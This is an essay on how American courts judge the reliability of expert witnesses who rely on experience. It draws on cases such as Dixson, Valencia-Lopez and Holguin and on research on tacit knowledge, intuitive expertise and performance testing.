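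The prosecution's expert was a St. Louis detective who had been a police officer for more than 30 years, 28 of them focused on drug crime. He had taken part in several hundred to a thousand drug arrests and about as many interviews, but he had no role in investigating Dixson. Dixson's lawyers objected that the detective relied on "personal, subjective experience" instead of quantifiable data and a reliable method for using them.

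The trial judge, Audrey Fleissig, held a hearing and allowed the detective to describe how drug dealers generally operate. She excluded his opinions that the seized drugs and the seized guns were each worth more than a drug addict would "be able to" possess. The prosecutors agreed to rephrase the opinion about the drugs and withdrew the one about the guns. They had already promised to drop any opinion about Dixson's intent, after his lawyers invoked a rule that stops experts from telling a jury whether a criminal defendant had the required state of mind.

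The Eighth Circuit affirmed in July 2026. It held that Rule 702 allowed opinions based on specialized knowledge before the 2023 amendment and still does. It also held that admissibility does not depend "exclusively" on whether an expert has quantifiable data or a measurable scientific basis. The word "exclusively" leaves a judge free to ask for data when someone could reasonably have collected them.

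The Eighth Circuit did not report why Fleissig excluded the two opinions, but those opinions clearly claimed more than the rest of the testimony. A detective who has interviewed hundreds of users and dealers can learn how much users commonly buy and what they pay. An opinion about what an addict is *able* to possess sets an upper limit on every addict's means, and a single addict with a good salary or an inheritance would refute it. A detective cannot easily learn that limit from arrests, since he mostly meets the people the police catch. In its notes, the committee responsible for the 2023 amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 justified policing such differences on the ground that jurors may lack the specialized knowledge to notice when an expert's conclusion goes beyond what its basis can support.

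Risinger had described how police testimony can drift from explaining the drug trade to drawing the conclusion for the jury. An officer first says that users generally cannot afford to hold more than a few grams, so larger amounts are generally for sale. He then says that ounces are for sale, and finally that "this was a sale amount."

The Eighth Circuit said less about why the admitted testimony was reliable. It listed the detective's years of experience, arrests and interviews, and observed that most jurors know little about the drug trade. Those points show that he was qualified and that his testimony could help the jury. But under the committee's notes from 2000, an expert who teaches a jury general principles must also be reliable, and the court did not discuss how Fleissig could know that the detective's generalizations were accurate. She had approved a range of topics, including packaging,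 street prices, common doses and the use of guns. An officer might know street prices well from undercover purchases but know much less about an addict's daily intake. Stating each claim separately would have exposed any such difference.

In the court's defense, other investigators could confirm or contradict a description of how dealers work, and Fleissig had postponed the trial so that Dixson could look for his own expert. The detective's distance from the case was also an advantage. Gross and Mnookin, in *Expert Information and Expert Evidence*, warn that when an officer testifies both as an expert and as a witness to the defendant's acts, jurors may give his account of those acts too much credit.

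The argument over the words "be able to" is typical of recent cases. Imwinkelried (2020) observes that lawyers now argue less over whether experts who rely on experience may testify and more over how those experts may word their opinions. In *Dixson*, rewording was enough to make one of the two opinions admissible.

### How narrowly to state the claim

A judge may be able to choose the outcome by choosing how to state the claim. A judge who asks only whether engineers can learn anything from looking at a tire will let Carlson testify. If the judge instead asks whether anyone has tested his rule on tires of exactly this age with exactly two badly repaired punctures, no expert could ever testify, because nobody will have run that test. Neither ruling would require the judge to say anything false about tires, and many such choices would survive an appeal because appeals courts review these rulings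 only for abuse of discretion.

Denbeaux and Risinger anticipated this problem and proposed two limits. The judge should state the claim narrowly enough that a lawyer cannot prove it with evidence about a different part of the field, and broadly enough that the answer could help decide other cases. Within those limits, they favor the narrowest reasonable statement. They would describe Carlson's claim as the ability to find a manufacturing defect in a very old, very worn tire by using his rule and his judgment of the marks.

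Their examples suggest a more useful test than the limits themselves. A judge can ask whether a proposed detail could plausibly change the expert's chance of being correct, and can ask the lawyer who wants to include it to explain how. Heavy wear belongs in the description of the claim because it could make a defect harder to recognize, but the first letter of the owner's surname does not, because it has no effect on whether Carlson is right. This test considerably reduces the judge's freedom but does not eliminate it, since people who know little about tires may disagree about what makes one hard to read.

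The reply also depends on judges being willing to follow it. Denbeaux and Risinger complain that most courts treated handwriting identification as a single skill when prosecutors offered it, and accepted a test of any part as proof of the whole. Yet the examiners' own literature distinguishes easier tasks from harder ones. For example, success at recognizing genuine signatures might be weak evidence of an examiner's ability to say who wrote a forged one. A judge who writes down the exact claim can still get it wrong, but the losing side can then point to the mistake.

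### Choosing the questions

Once the claim is clear, the judge has to decide what to ask about it. The Daubert factors are available, but a witness with no theory or technique to test may have little to say about them. In 2000 the rule-makers listed five further questions in their notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, drawn from rulings before and after *Daubert*:

- Did the opinion grow out of work the expert did independently of the lawsuit, or did the expert develop it in order to testify?
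- Did the expert stretch an accepted premise to reach an unfounded conclusion?
- Did the expert adequately account for obvious alternative explanations?
- Was the expert as careful as he would be in his regular work, outside paid consulting for lawyers?
- Is the expert's field known to reach reliable results for this type of opinion?

Judges still use this list. The National Academies cite a 2022 ruling in litigation over a Marriott data breach as a good summary of it.

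A judge can ask most of these questions of someone who has never framed a hypothesis. A detective who thinks that a large quantity of drugs points to dealing can say whether he considered that some users buy in bulk. But a bad answer is not always a reason to exclude the testimony. Handwriting examiners do much of their work for courts, so it means little that one of them formed an opinion for a trial. A doctor can investigate the cause of a patient's injury only after it happens, and by then a lawsuit may already be likely. An expert who has reasonably ruled out the most obvious alternative explanations may testify even if others remain, and the jury can consider those when weighing the opinion.

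The question about the field is the hardest to answer, because the judge needs information from outside the field. Denbeaux and Risinger propose an "astrology test" for evaluating the answers, under which a reason for trusting an expert should be one that an astrologer could not plausibly give. Astrologers have long experience, publications, professional groups and shared standards of practice, so these alone are not enough.

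By that standard, one of the committee's examples looks weak. To show that experience can support reliable testimony, the committee cited a 1997 appeal in which the court allowed a handwriting examiner to testify. He had years of practice and extensive training, and he had explained his method in detail, but an astrologer could offer all of that too. The examiner may have been very good at his work, but Denbeaux and Risinger, who would want to see tests of the skill, point out that handwriting examiners do not ordinarily find out whether they were right.

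Scholars have also tried to match the questions to the kind of statement an expert makes. Gross and Mnookin divide expert statements into three groups. A description is a report of an observation, a translation or a calculation, such as how far a brake shoe has worn down. Instruction is general information about facts or customs. An assessment is a conclusion about a particular case, such as what caused a fire, who wrote a letter or what a house is worth.

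When an expert gives a description, the judge mainly needs to know how good the expert is at the job, and the best check is for another expert to repeat the work. That check is not always available. An officer who tells a jury that a "nick" is a five-dollar bag of cocaine is translating, much like someone translating from German, but it is much harder to find a second translator who knows the slang and has no stake in the case. When an expert gives an assessment, the judge must also ask whether the method can produce a correct answer, even in a respected field. Doctors, for instance, sometimes use unsound methods.

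Gross and Mnookin relate their distinction between instruction and assessment to Imwinkelried's earlier distinction between an expert's major premise (a general principle) and minor premise (the facts of the case). When an agent interprets a wiretapped conversation, the general principle is that drug traffickers regularly use code words. A judge can accept that principle and still doubt that the agent has understood this conversation. The detective in *Dixson* supplied general principles and left the jurors to apply them to the defendant.

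Risinger would ask very little of a witness who only summarizes everyday experience. His example is a man with 35 years in the wholesale shoe business who explains how the trade works. Jurors would know the same things if they had spent 35 years there, so they can evaluate him almost as they would an ordinary witness. Risinger would demand much more of an expert who uses a subjective skill to infer something the jurors cannot see for themselves, particularly if the expert's ordinary work does not reveal mistakes.

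But his reason for trusting the shoe trader does not apply to every witness who summarizes experience. The trader probably could not have survived in a competitive business if he badly misunderstood it. A detective does not go out of business if he is wrong about how much users buy, so a judge has more reason to ask him where his generalizations come from.

Cost can also limit what a judge may reasonably ask. Graham (2000), in *The Expert Witness Predicament*, notes that an engineer who says a product could have been safer would often have to build and test the alternative design to satisfy the Daubert factors, which may cost more than the client or the lawsuit can bear. A judge can still ask for drawings, calculations and examples of similar designs in use, since none of these requires a working prototype. Expense therefore did not excuse the expert in *Watkins*, who made no drawings and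 threw away his calculations.

| Witness and typical claim | Questions a judge can get answered | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Land appraiser: "This field was worth $400,000." | Which sales did the appraiser compare, and why those? Would a bank get the same estimate? | The correct price, since there may be no single right answer |
| Drug detective: "Dealers often keep guns near their drugs." | How many dealers has he dealt with, and how did he learn this? Do other investigators agree? Does the opinion go beyond what he saw? | How common the practice is among dealers the police never catch |
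| Handwriting examiner: "The defendant signed this check." | Has anyone tested this examiner, or others like her, on signatures of this kind? How did they do? | Whether she was right in her past cases |
| Design engineer: "A guard would have prevented this injury." | Are there drawings and calculations? Does a similar product have such a guard? Could it create new dangers? | How the guard would perform in use, if nobody can afford to build one |

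The judge must also decide how much reliability to demand, as the example of the land appraiser shows. In an ordinary civil case, as Risinger describes it, appraisers rarely agree on which sales are comparable, and each shades the figure toward his own side as far as he plausibly can. If he goes too far, the jury is likely to move toward the other appraiser's number. The jury can choose any figure between the two, and the result is usually acceptable even though neither appraiser is very dependable. Risinger would demand more reliability from the same appraiser in a fraud prosecution where the charge was a felony only if the land was worth more than a specific amount.

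Denbeaux and Risinger argue more generally that evidence reliable enough for a civil case may not be reliable enough for a prosecutor to use, and they admit that many lawyers regard this as heresy. Rule 702 sets the same standard of proof for admissibility in every case, a preponderance of the evidence, but it does not specify how often a method must be right to count as reliable. A judge could therefore require greater accuracy when someone's liberty is at stake. Denbeaux and Risinger thought in 2003 that courts were generally doing the opposite and accepting less reliable experts from prosecutors than from people suing for damages.

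## Asking the witness to explain how experience supports the opinion

Once the trial judge has fixed the claim, the judge can ask the witness how he knows it is true. The committee that amended Rule 702 in 2000 made this a duty for any witness who relies "solely or primarily" on experience. In its notes, printed by govinfo, the committee wrote that such a witness must explain three things:

1. how the experience leads to the conclusion;
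2. why the experience is a sufficient basis for the opinion;
3. how the witness reliably applied the experience to the facts.

Suppose a harbor pilot testifies that a tanker was going too fast for the fog. He explains how his experience leads to that opinion if he says that tankers of that size need more than a mile to stop and that he could see for half a mile that morning. His experience is a sufficient basis for the opinion only if he has handled enough tankers to know their stopping distance, and thirty years on tugboats might not be enough. To apply his experience reliably to the facts, he must also have taken account of how heavily this tanker was loaded.

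The committee acknowledged that in some fields, much reliable expert testimony rests mainly or entirely on experience. But it rejected the idea that judges should be more lenient with experts from outside science, and it wrote that gatekeeping requires more than "taking the expert's word for it." It also wrote that the more subjective and controversial an expert's inquiry is, the more likely a judge should be to exclude the testimony.

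### A principle and a method for code words

Rule 702 requires "reliable principles and methods", an awkward phrase for a police officer's testimony based on experience. The committee therefore gave the example of an agent who tells a jury what the code words in a drug deal meant. The agent's principle is that traffickers regularly use code words, and the method is "the application of extensive experience to analyze the meaning of the conversations." If both are reliable and the agent applies them reliably, the judge should admit the testimony.

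The committee called the agent's method the application of extensive experience, but did not describe how it works. That phrase could apply to an agent who guesses at the meaning of a call as well as to one who decodes it correctly. A judge needs a fuller explanation to tell them apart.

The Ninth Circuit asked for more in *United States v. Hermanek* (2002). FBI agent Broderick, who had led the investigation of a cocaine ring in the San Francisco Bay area, testified for about 14 days. The defendants accepted that he could translate established slang, such as "boy" for heroin, and a kind of pig Latin in which "one" becomes "wizone", but they objected to his interpretations of words he first encountered in their case. For instance, he told the jury that "cookies" and "Gucci watches" meant cocaine, and that two "microwaves under the sink" meant two kilograms of it.

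When defense lawyers asked how he knew, Broderick said he relied on context, which included his knowledge of the defendants, his earlier investigation of them, the calls as a whole, the seized evidence, and an informant who had taken part in one of the calls. The informant first told investigators that his call was about a pound of marijuana for $5,200, and later said it was about a kilogram of cocaine for $15,200.

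The court found this explanation too vague. Even if Broderick had shown in detail that the defendants dealt in cocaine, he would still have had to explain how he used that fact to work out the meaning of particular words. The judges suspected that he sometimes interpreted a word to mean cocaine only because he believed the speakers were cocaine traffickers. That reasoning is circular, since the prosecution was using the words to prove that the speakers trafficked in cocaine.

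The same court approved Broderick's translation of numbers, although he had read "39" as $13,900 in one call and as $3,900 in another. The prosecutors had described the code, in which dealers often left off the first ten thousand dollars, and had cited about 25 examples of price codes from the recordings. Broderick also gave reasons when he interpreted a number differently from usual.

In another cocaine case, the Fifth Circuit upheld the testimony of an agent named Kimbell, who had described his method step by step. He learned how the suspect normally talked, looked for words that made no sense in the conversation, and compared those words with events in the investigation. Another agent could apply the same steps to the same recordings and check whether they led to the same interpretation.

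### The "almost nil" estimate

In *United States v. Enrique Valencia-Lopez*, Bennett (2020) applied the requirement to an opinion about how often something happens. Valencia-Lopez, a truck driver, brought a load of bell peppers from Sinaloa, Mexico, to the border crossing at Nogales, Arizona, where inspectors found 6,230 kilograms of marijuana among the peppers.

His defense was duress. He testified that when he stopped to use a bathroom about 80 kilometers south of the border, two armed men forced him to lie face down in the back of their car. They took the truck and returned it about ninety minutes later. Then they told him to keep driving north and pretend nothing had happened, or they would kill him and his family. They had also taken his wallet for a time, which held a driver's license with his home address. He believed that the cartels had already killed his brother, and he showed the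 jury scars from an earlier trip, when cartel members had shot him in the back.

The prosecution responded by calling Matthew Hall, a supervisor at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Prosecutors had said before trial that Hall would testify that traffickers do not typically use couriers who are unaware of the drugs, and that a threatened courier puts the load at greater risk of seizure. The defense lawyers objected that he had no method. The trial judge, Jennifer Zipps, told them they could question Hall at trial before she accepted him as an expert, but she then did not let them. She ruled that their objections went more to weight than to admissibility, and that issues such as testing "don't apply to experts such as Agent Hall."

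A prosecutor then asked Hall how likely traffickers were to entrust a large load to a commercial driver they had threatened. "Almost nil," he answered. "Almost nil, almost none." The prosecutors had never told the judge or the defense that he would say this. They repeated the point in closing argument. The jury convicted Valencia-Lopez, and Zipps imposed a sentence of 120 months.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the convictions by two votes to one. Zipps had never found Hall's testimony reliable, and Bennett held that calling an objection a matter of weight is not such a finding. He considered a second error more important, that nothing connected Hall's career to his estimate, and an explicit finding would not have cured it. Hall had obtained a trucking license while working undercover in trafficking organizations, and had conducted or read thousands of interviews. Bennett agreed that this qualified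 him to describe how traffickers operate and what they risk by using a coerced driver. But he considered describing that risk "a far cry" from saying that traffickers almost never take it.

Hall could have supported the estimate by counting cases or by reasoning from the traffickers' interests. He had taken part in 20 to 30 investigations at the Nogales crossing, but he offered no count. Even if he had learned the truth about 25 loaded trucks and none of the drivers had acted under threat, that would not show that coercion is almost unknown. If traffickers coerce one driver in twenty, there is still a 28 percent chance that 25 trucks would include no coerced driver.

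Traffickers have reason to avoid coercing drivers, because a frightened driver may go to the police, but a driver whose family is in danger also has a strong motive to obey. The defense's own expert, Chalk, testified that cartels use both coerced and willing couriers. Without evidence of how traffickers weigh these considerations, an agent cannot infer "almost nil" from the risk that a driver will go to the police.

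On appeal, the prosecution argued that Hall had met the rule's requirements by fully explaining his background. Bennett thought this "well off the mark." He saw "a strong argument that reliability becomes more, not less, important" when an opinion based on experience can't be checked by routine testing, error rates or peer review.

He did not develop the argument, but it is easy to complete. When a laboratory technique has a known error rate, the other side can tell the jury the rate, and other scientists have had a chance to find the technique's faults. Jurors who hear a federal agent's estimate have neither protection. If the judge then drops the inquiry because testing is unavailable, nobody will have checked the opinion before the jury hears it. Bennett imagined a civil suit over a death after an inoculation, in which a doctor is asked how likely it was that the inoculation caused the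 death and replies only "Almost nil, almost none." No judge would admit that answer without rigorously examining its basis.

Judge John Owens dissented. He thought an appeals court could examine the record for itself, and that this record showed Hall's testimony was reliable whether or not Zipps had said so. Hall had worked in law enforcement for almost two decades and had interviewed more than 1,000 people involved in drug smuggling. He also drew on confidential informants, case files and police databases, and defense lawyers had cross-examined him extensively about his sources.

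The dissent recognizes how little evidence anyone could have. Traffickers don't publish records of the drivers they threaten, and the people Hall interviewed are among the few who might know. Bennett also never described a method that would have satisfied him. But Owens's list shows that Hall was well placed to learn about coerced drivers without showing what he had learned. Hall might have said that he had asked dozens of recruiters how they found their drivers, and then told the court their answers. That would have given a judge something to evaluate, and the majority left the prosecutors free to offer such an explanation at a new trial.

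### When knowledge and experience are enough

Owens drew on a line of Ninth Circuit decisions that goes back to Jones (2000), in *United States of America v. Lavern Hankey*. (Robert Jones, a visiting trial judge from Oregon, is not the Edith Jones who wrote *Watkins*.) Hankey and a man named Welch were tried for dealing the drug PCP. Welch testified that the supplier, known as "Poo", was a local rapper who shared Hankey's nickname. To suggest that Welch had a motive to lie, prosecutors called Mark Anderson, a police officer in Compton, California. Anderson said that the two defendants belonged to affiliated gangs, and that a member who testified against another would be beaten or killed.

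In *Hankey*, Jones held that the Daubert factors do not apply to gang testimony like Anderson's, because its reliability "depends heavily on the knowledge and experience of the expert". Prosecutors have since cited *Hankey* instead of explaining how an expert's experience supports the opinion. In a case about the gang MS-13, a judge in the Northern District of California complained that the prosecution had again failed to disclose the specific bases of its gang experts' opinions. The prosecution had said only that the opinions rested on "training and experience", and cited *Hankey*.

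Anderson had explained a good deal when the trial judge questioned him at length without the jury present. He had known both defendants for ten years or more, and both had told him that they were gang members. He inferred that they still were because they lived in the neighborhood and spent time with other members, whereas people who quit a gang, he reasoned, leave town. A defense lawyer could have attacked that inference by finding someone who had quit and stayed in town. Anderson also admitted that he had not seen another defense witness, Rogers, for several years, and the judge barred him from telling the jury that Rogers belonged to a gang.

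The judge was less demanding about Anderson's opinion on retaliation. Anderson based it on conversations with gang members and other officers, and Jones's account does not show that anyone asked Anderson how often gangs punished witnesses. His phrase "either be beaten or killed" was almost as absolute as Hall's "almost nil". However, the judge did tell jurors to use the testimony only in assessing what Welch had said.

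Nguyen (2022), in *United States of America v. Enrique Holguin*, tried to define when experience is enough. Her opinion allows an expert to rely on experience alone to describe how a gang works or to translate familiar expressions. An expert who interprets an expression he has not met before must also explain how he did it. In either case, the trial judge must make an explicit finding of reliability, which the judge in *Holguin* had not done. Nguyen still upheld the convictions because she thought the testimony itself showed that the experts were reliable.

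The most disputed testimony was about a letter Holguin had sent to an imprisoned gang leader. Holguin wrote that he and some friends in "Chino" had "looked out for the ranch", and that a man in "palm" springs wanted to know who had given them permission. Rene Enriquez, a former member of the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, interpreted the letter for the jury. He said that Chino meant Chino State Prison, Palm Springs meant a wing of it called Palm Hall, and the ranch meant a *mesa*, a committee of inmates who control a prison and raise money for a member of the Mexican Mafia.

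Enriquez explained that "Palm Springs" meant Palm Hall, which had been the organization's headquarters. The prison named its housing units after trees, and people usually called this one "Palmas" or Palm Springs. When a lawyer asked him about the ranch, Enriquez read out a sentence from the letter and said that it "in itself" meant that the men had formed a mesa. Judge Marsha Berzon, who dissented on this point, wrote that he had merely restated his conclusion. Nguyen found the explanation adequate as a whole, although "more intuitive than systematic", because Enriquez knew how mesas operated and his reading made sense of the entire message.

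Nguyen's argument has some merit. An interpreter can support one doubtful word by showing that it fits everything around it, and a quarrel over permission fits a committee that needs authorization. But such a quarrel would also fit a group that kept order among its own friends and collected no money. Enriquez gave no reason to prefer his reading to that one, and the difference mattered because the prosecution used the mesa to prove racketeering. Berzon was right about the ranch. Enriquez had explained Palm Springs, so it was fair to expect an explanation there too.

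The Ninth Circuit continued this line of cases in *United States of America v. Henry Benson* (2025), a short memorandum that does not bind later courts. An agent named Nehring had testified that guns are tools of the drug trade, and the prosecution had evidence that a shotgun was near pills and pill-making supplies in Benson's bedroom. Benson argued that the trial judge had treated the agent's qualifications as proof of reliability. The panel disagreed because the judge had made separate findings on qualifications and reliability. It quoted *Hankey* and listed the questions that *Holguin* allows a judge to ask: whether the expert's experience supports the conclusion, whether the reasoning is circular or speculative, and whether the expert has explained it adequately. These are good questions, but the panel did not report how Nehring had answered them, so a reader cannot tell how closely the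 trial judge had looked.

The two lines of cases are compatible as statements of law. *Hankey* is about what kind of evidence can show that a witness is reliable, and *Valencia-Lopez* is about whether that evidence supports the particular opinion. An agent who has heard a hundred dealers call heroin "boy" can meet all three of the committee's demands by saying so. He has more to explain the further his opinion goes beyond what he has repeatedly seen and heard.

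In *United States v. Castro Alavez* (2026), a methamphetamine case from Hawaii, the Ninth Circuit reviewed the testimony of Detective Kelly Moniz, who had twenty years of experience and had investigated more than 300 drug cases. He told the jury that drawings from the defendant's bag showed Jesus Malverde and Santa Muerte, and that traffickers pray to them for protection and wealth. The court repeated *Hankey*'s remark about knowledge and experience, then cited *Valencia-Lopez* and held that Moniz should not have given this opinion because, although he knew a great deal about drug trafficking, he had had only "minimal exposure" to its religious imagery. *Helpful decision on attempted drug crimes and expert testimony* (2026), a blog post from Devin's Digest, reproduces the key passages.

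Judges still disagree about who must connect the witness's career to the opinion. Owens inferred the connection from a long and relevant career, and Nguyen did much the same with the ranch. The Eighth Circuit's *Dixson* ruling, which lists the detective's years and arrests, also leans toward inferring it. Bennett and Berzon wanted the witness to state the connection, and the committee's notes support their view by putting the duty to explain on the witness.

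### Skill that resists explanation

The committee's demands assume that people who know something can say how they know it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, denied this in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can recognize a friend's face among thousands but usually cannot say how. A judgment is tacit when the person who makes it cannot fully put its grounds into words.

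In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers toward that side, so the bicycle follows a curve. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve must vary inversely with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the cyclist must turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. A court that admitted only people who could explain how to balance would exclude most cyclists and admit a physicist who had never ridden a bicycle.

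A witness may also give a sincere explanation that is false. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it.

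Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own judgments often do not observe the causes and rely instead on common beliefs about what would cause such judgments. As evidence, they noted that people who only heard an experiment described tended to suggest the same causes as its participants. On this view, a witness's explanation may show which reasons sound good in his profession rather than why he reached his opinion. Judges who reward good explanations would then favor fluent witnesses over skilled ones, and witnesses who testify often can practice being fluent.

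These experiments are weaker evidence about experts than about shoppers, because the participants had no special skill and little reason to care about their answers. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon also thought the conclusion too broad, and argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task. But expert witnesses usually explain their reasoning months later, when Ericsson and Simon would also expect errors.

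The judge mainly needs reasons to believe the opinion, and the other side can check those reasons even if they played no part in forming it. The objection is therefore less damaging than it would be if the judge wanted to know what went on in the witness's mind. Enriquez may have recognized "Palm Springs" in an instant and thought of the tree names later, but the other side can still check whether Chino had a housing unit called Palm Hall.

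Even a partial explanation gives the other side something to examine. Prosecutors in *Hermanek* had listed "Gucci watches" among the drug terms Broderick knew, and he told the jury that he was familiar with the term. On cross-examination he conceded that he had never heard anyone use it for drugs before. His reliance on the informant also revealed another interpretation he needed to rule out, because the informant had first described his own call as a marijuana deal.

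An expert's interpretation is especially easy to check when it includes figures. Another expert in *Holguin*, Agent Steven Paris, interpreted a call in which a dealer said he had "a hundred and forty" and five grams left to make up three hundred. Paris took this to mean that the dealer owed $300 for drugs he had received on credit and would sell the five grams to raise the balance. If the dealer already had $140, he had to sell the grams for $160, or $32 each. In a different call, Paris took "a half ... for two-fifty" to mean half an ounce of methamphetamine, or about $18 a gram. Small amounts usually cost more per gram, so both readings may be right. But a lawyer could ask about the difference and compare both figures with street prices at the time, which would not have been possible if Paris had said only that the men were discussing drugs.

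These checks are most useful before the jury hears the opinion. Broderick made his admission about the watches after he had given the jury his interpretation. Berzon would therefore require a hearing, or questioning by the lawyers without the jury present, whenever a police expert relies on experience alone. Nguyen recommended this but did not require it. A judge can also ask for the explanation in writing. The committee's notes mention a case in which the trial judge repeatedly ordered the experts to explain their reasoning in affidavits, but they never did so adequately.

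Insisting on an explanation can exclude correct opinions. Broderick was probably right about both the watches and the cookies. Another agent testified that the Gucci logo often appears on packages of cocaine. And after police saw a customer throw a bag of cocaine from a car, one of the defendants said on a recorded call that the man "had to toss a couple of little cookies." But Broderick could have given the judge a reason to accept his readings by citing both facts, so his difficulty was not that his knowledge was tacit.

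A witness whose skill really is tacit can explain less. A perfume tester may be unable to say how she recognizes an odor, but she can say how she trained, which odors she tends to confuse, and whether she knew what answer the lawyer wanted before she smelled the sample. Her replies might give the judge good reason to exclude her, but even satisfactory replies would not show whether she can tell one odor from another.

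## Testing the judgment when the reasoning cannot be tested

A perfume tester who cannot explain how she recognizes an odor can still name it, and the name is either right or wrong. A lawyer's assistant can test her by pouring samples from labeled bottles, hiding the labels and recording her answers. Her score is evidence of her skill, even though she has no theory that anyone could test.

In *Kumho Tire*, Breyer imagined a tester "able to distinguish among 140 odors at a sniff." Someone guessing at random would name a sample correctly one time in 140. Over 20 samples, fewer than one guesser in 2,000 would get three or more right, so a tester who got 18 right would be doing more than guessing.

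A test of 20 samples would be informative but not conclusive. If the tester knew enough to narrow each sample to ten candidates, she would get about two of the 20 right by guessing. If the lawsuit depends on whether she can distinguish two similar odors, the assistant should test her on those two. A guess would then be right half the time, and about one guesser in 50 would get 15 or more right out of 20, so the judge should require a high score.

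Breyer did not propose such a trial. He thought it might be useful to ask whether others in the field would recognize the perfume tester's preparation as acceptable. That is a weaker test, because accepted training is evidence of skill only if the training works. For engineers, he suggested asking how often their method has produced errors. That question suits the perfume tester even better, because anyone with labeled bottles can check her answers.

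Carlson's judgment would have been harder to score, but a tire company could have scored it. A manufacturer can run some tires with too little air until they fail, build others with known defects, and ask an expert to sort them by cause of failure. According to an affidavit that Breyer cited, tire engineers already examine experimental test tires by eye.

### Whether experience could have taught the skill

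Judges often have to rule on a witness nobody has tested. The judge can then ask whether the witness's kind of experience could have taught the skill. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein proposed two conditions for this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein for studying fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were often good. They wrote the paper to find out where they disagreed, and agreed on more than they had expected.

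Their first condition is that the environment must contain regular cues that are fairly dependable guides to what a person wants to know. The second is that the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can meet both conditions, because infection changes how a baby looks and behaves, and a blood test soon shows whether the nurse was right to worry. People who forecast political events years ahead get plenty of practice, but the events are too irregular for practice to help much. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure of one they had no chance to learn properly.

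The perfume tester probably meets both conditions, since someone could tell her at once what was in each bottle she trained on. A handwriting examiner may have regular cues to learn from, but she seldom gets feedback. If the jury convicts a defendant she has named, she may take the verdict as confirmation, even though her testimony may have caused it. Kahneman and Klein described a similar case, taken from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, of an early twentieth-century physician who was proud of his ability to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the people he had picked out.

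Experts can work for decades without discovering such errors. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) describes an FBI study of hair comparison under a microscope. FBI researchers used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had associated with each other, and found that nine of the pairs came from different people. Without the DNA tests, the examiners would have had no reason to think they were wrong about those nine pairs.

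Feedback can also mislead when it reaches an expert in only some cases. Suppose an agent deals with 1,000 drug couriers, and traffickers coerced 50 of them. Most of the 50 keep quiet because the traffickers can still reach their families, and investigators do not believe some of the others, so only five cases are confirmed. The agent would conclude from his experience that traffickers coerce 0.5 percent of couriers, but the true rate is 5 percent. He could sincerely testify that the chance is "almost nil", as the agent in *Valencia-Lopez* did, and be wrong by a factor of ten. More experience would not correct him. After 10,000 couriers, he would have 50 confirmed cases and the same estimate, and he would probably be more confident in it.

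Investigators could also make the opposite error and believe too many false claims of duress. A judge can look for either error by asking the witness how he would have found out if he had been wrong. If an agent can answer only that coerced drivers would have told him, he has no way of counting the coerced drivers who did not tell him.

Experts' estimates of how common something is deserve particular suspicion. Kristy Martire and colleagues (2018) asked handwriting experts and novices how often various features occur in people's writing. Some evidence suggested that the experts did better, but even the best participant's estimates were off by an average of 18.5 percentage points, compared with 25 for guessing. An examiner who calls two samples a match because they share an unusual letter relies on an estimate of this kind.

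Neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions is conclusive. Someone may learn nothing from excellent feedback, and handwriting examiners may have learned from training samples what they could not learn from casework. The conditions help a judge decide how much to rely on years of experience when nothing better is available, but they do not replace finding out how often the expert is right.

### How to design a performance test

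In a performance test, the tester knows the right answers and the expert does not. Forensic scientists often call a large test of this kind a black-box study, because the researchers record what the experts are given and what they conclude without examining how they decide.

Hiding the answer is not always enough, since an expert may also pick up hints from the surrounding facts. The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues found that fingerprint examiners reached different conclusions about the same prints depending on what irrelevant information they had received. Examiners also sometimes disagreed with their own earlier conclusions. A good test therefore withholds any information the expert does not need for the task. Ideally, the expert does not know it is a test, because people who know they are being scored may take more care than usual. A laboratory can hide the test by mixing prepared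 samples into ordinary casework.

The samples also have to be as difficult as the real work. The president of Collaborative Testing Services, which supplies proficiency tests to crime laboratories, has acknowledged that "easy tests are favored by the community" that buys them. Some firearms studies were easy in a less obvious way, because the guns they gave examiners included every gun that had fired the bullets. An examiner could be right just by choosing the most similar gun, as in a multiple-choice exam. Real cases also require examiners to tell when the correct gun is missing, because the police may never have found it.

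A test also needs enough trials to rule out a high error rate. If an expert's true error rate is *p*, her chance of completing 60 independent trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance does not fall to one in 20 until *p* reaches about 4.9 percent, so a perfect score is still reasonably compatible with an error rate of nearly 5 percent. To bring that limit down to 1 percent, she would need about 300 trials without a mistake. The perfume tester's 20 samples can show that she has a skill, but even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of almost 14 percent.

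Judges need two error rates, because an expert can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a report of something that is absent, such as a defect in a sound tire or a match between two people's fingerprints. A false negative is a failure to report something that is present. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 failed tires were defective, and that an expert detects 90 percent of the defects but sees a defect in 20 percent of the other tires. He correctly identifies 90 defective tires and wrongly reports a defect in 180 of the other 900, so only one in three of his 270 findings of a defect is correct.

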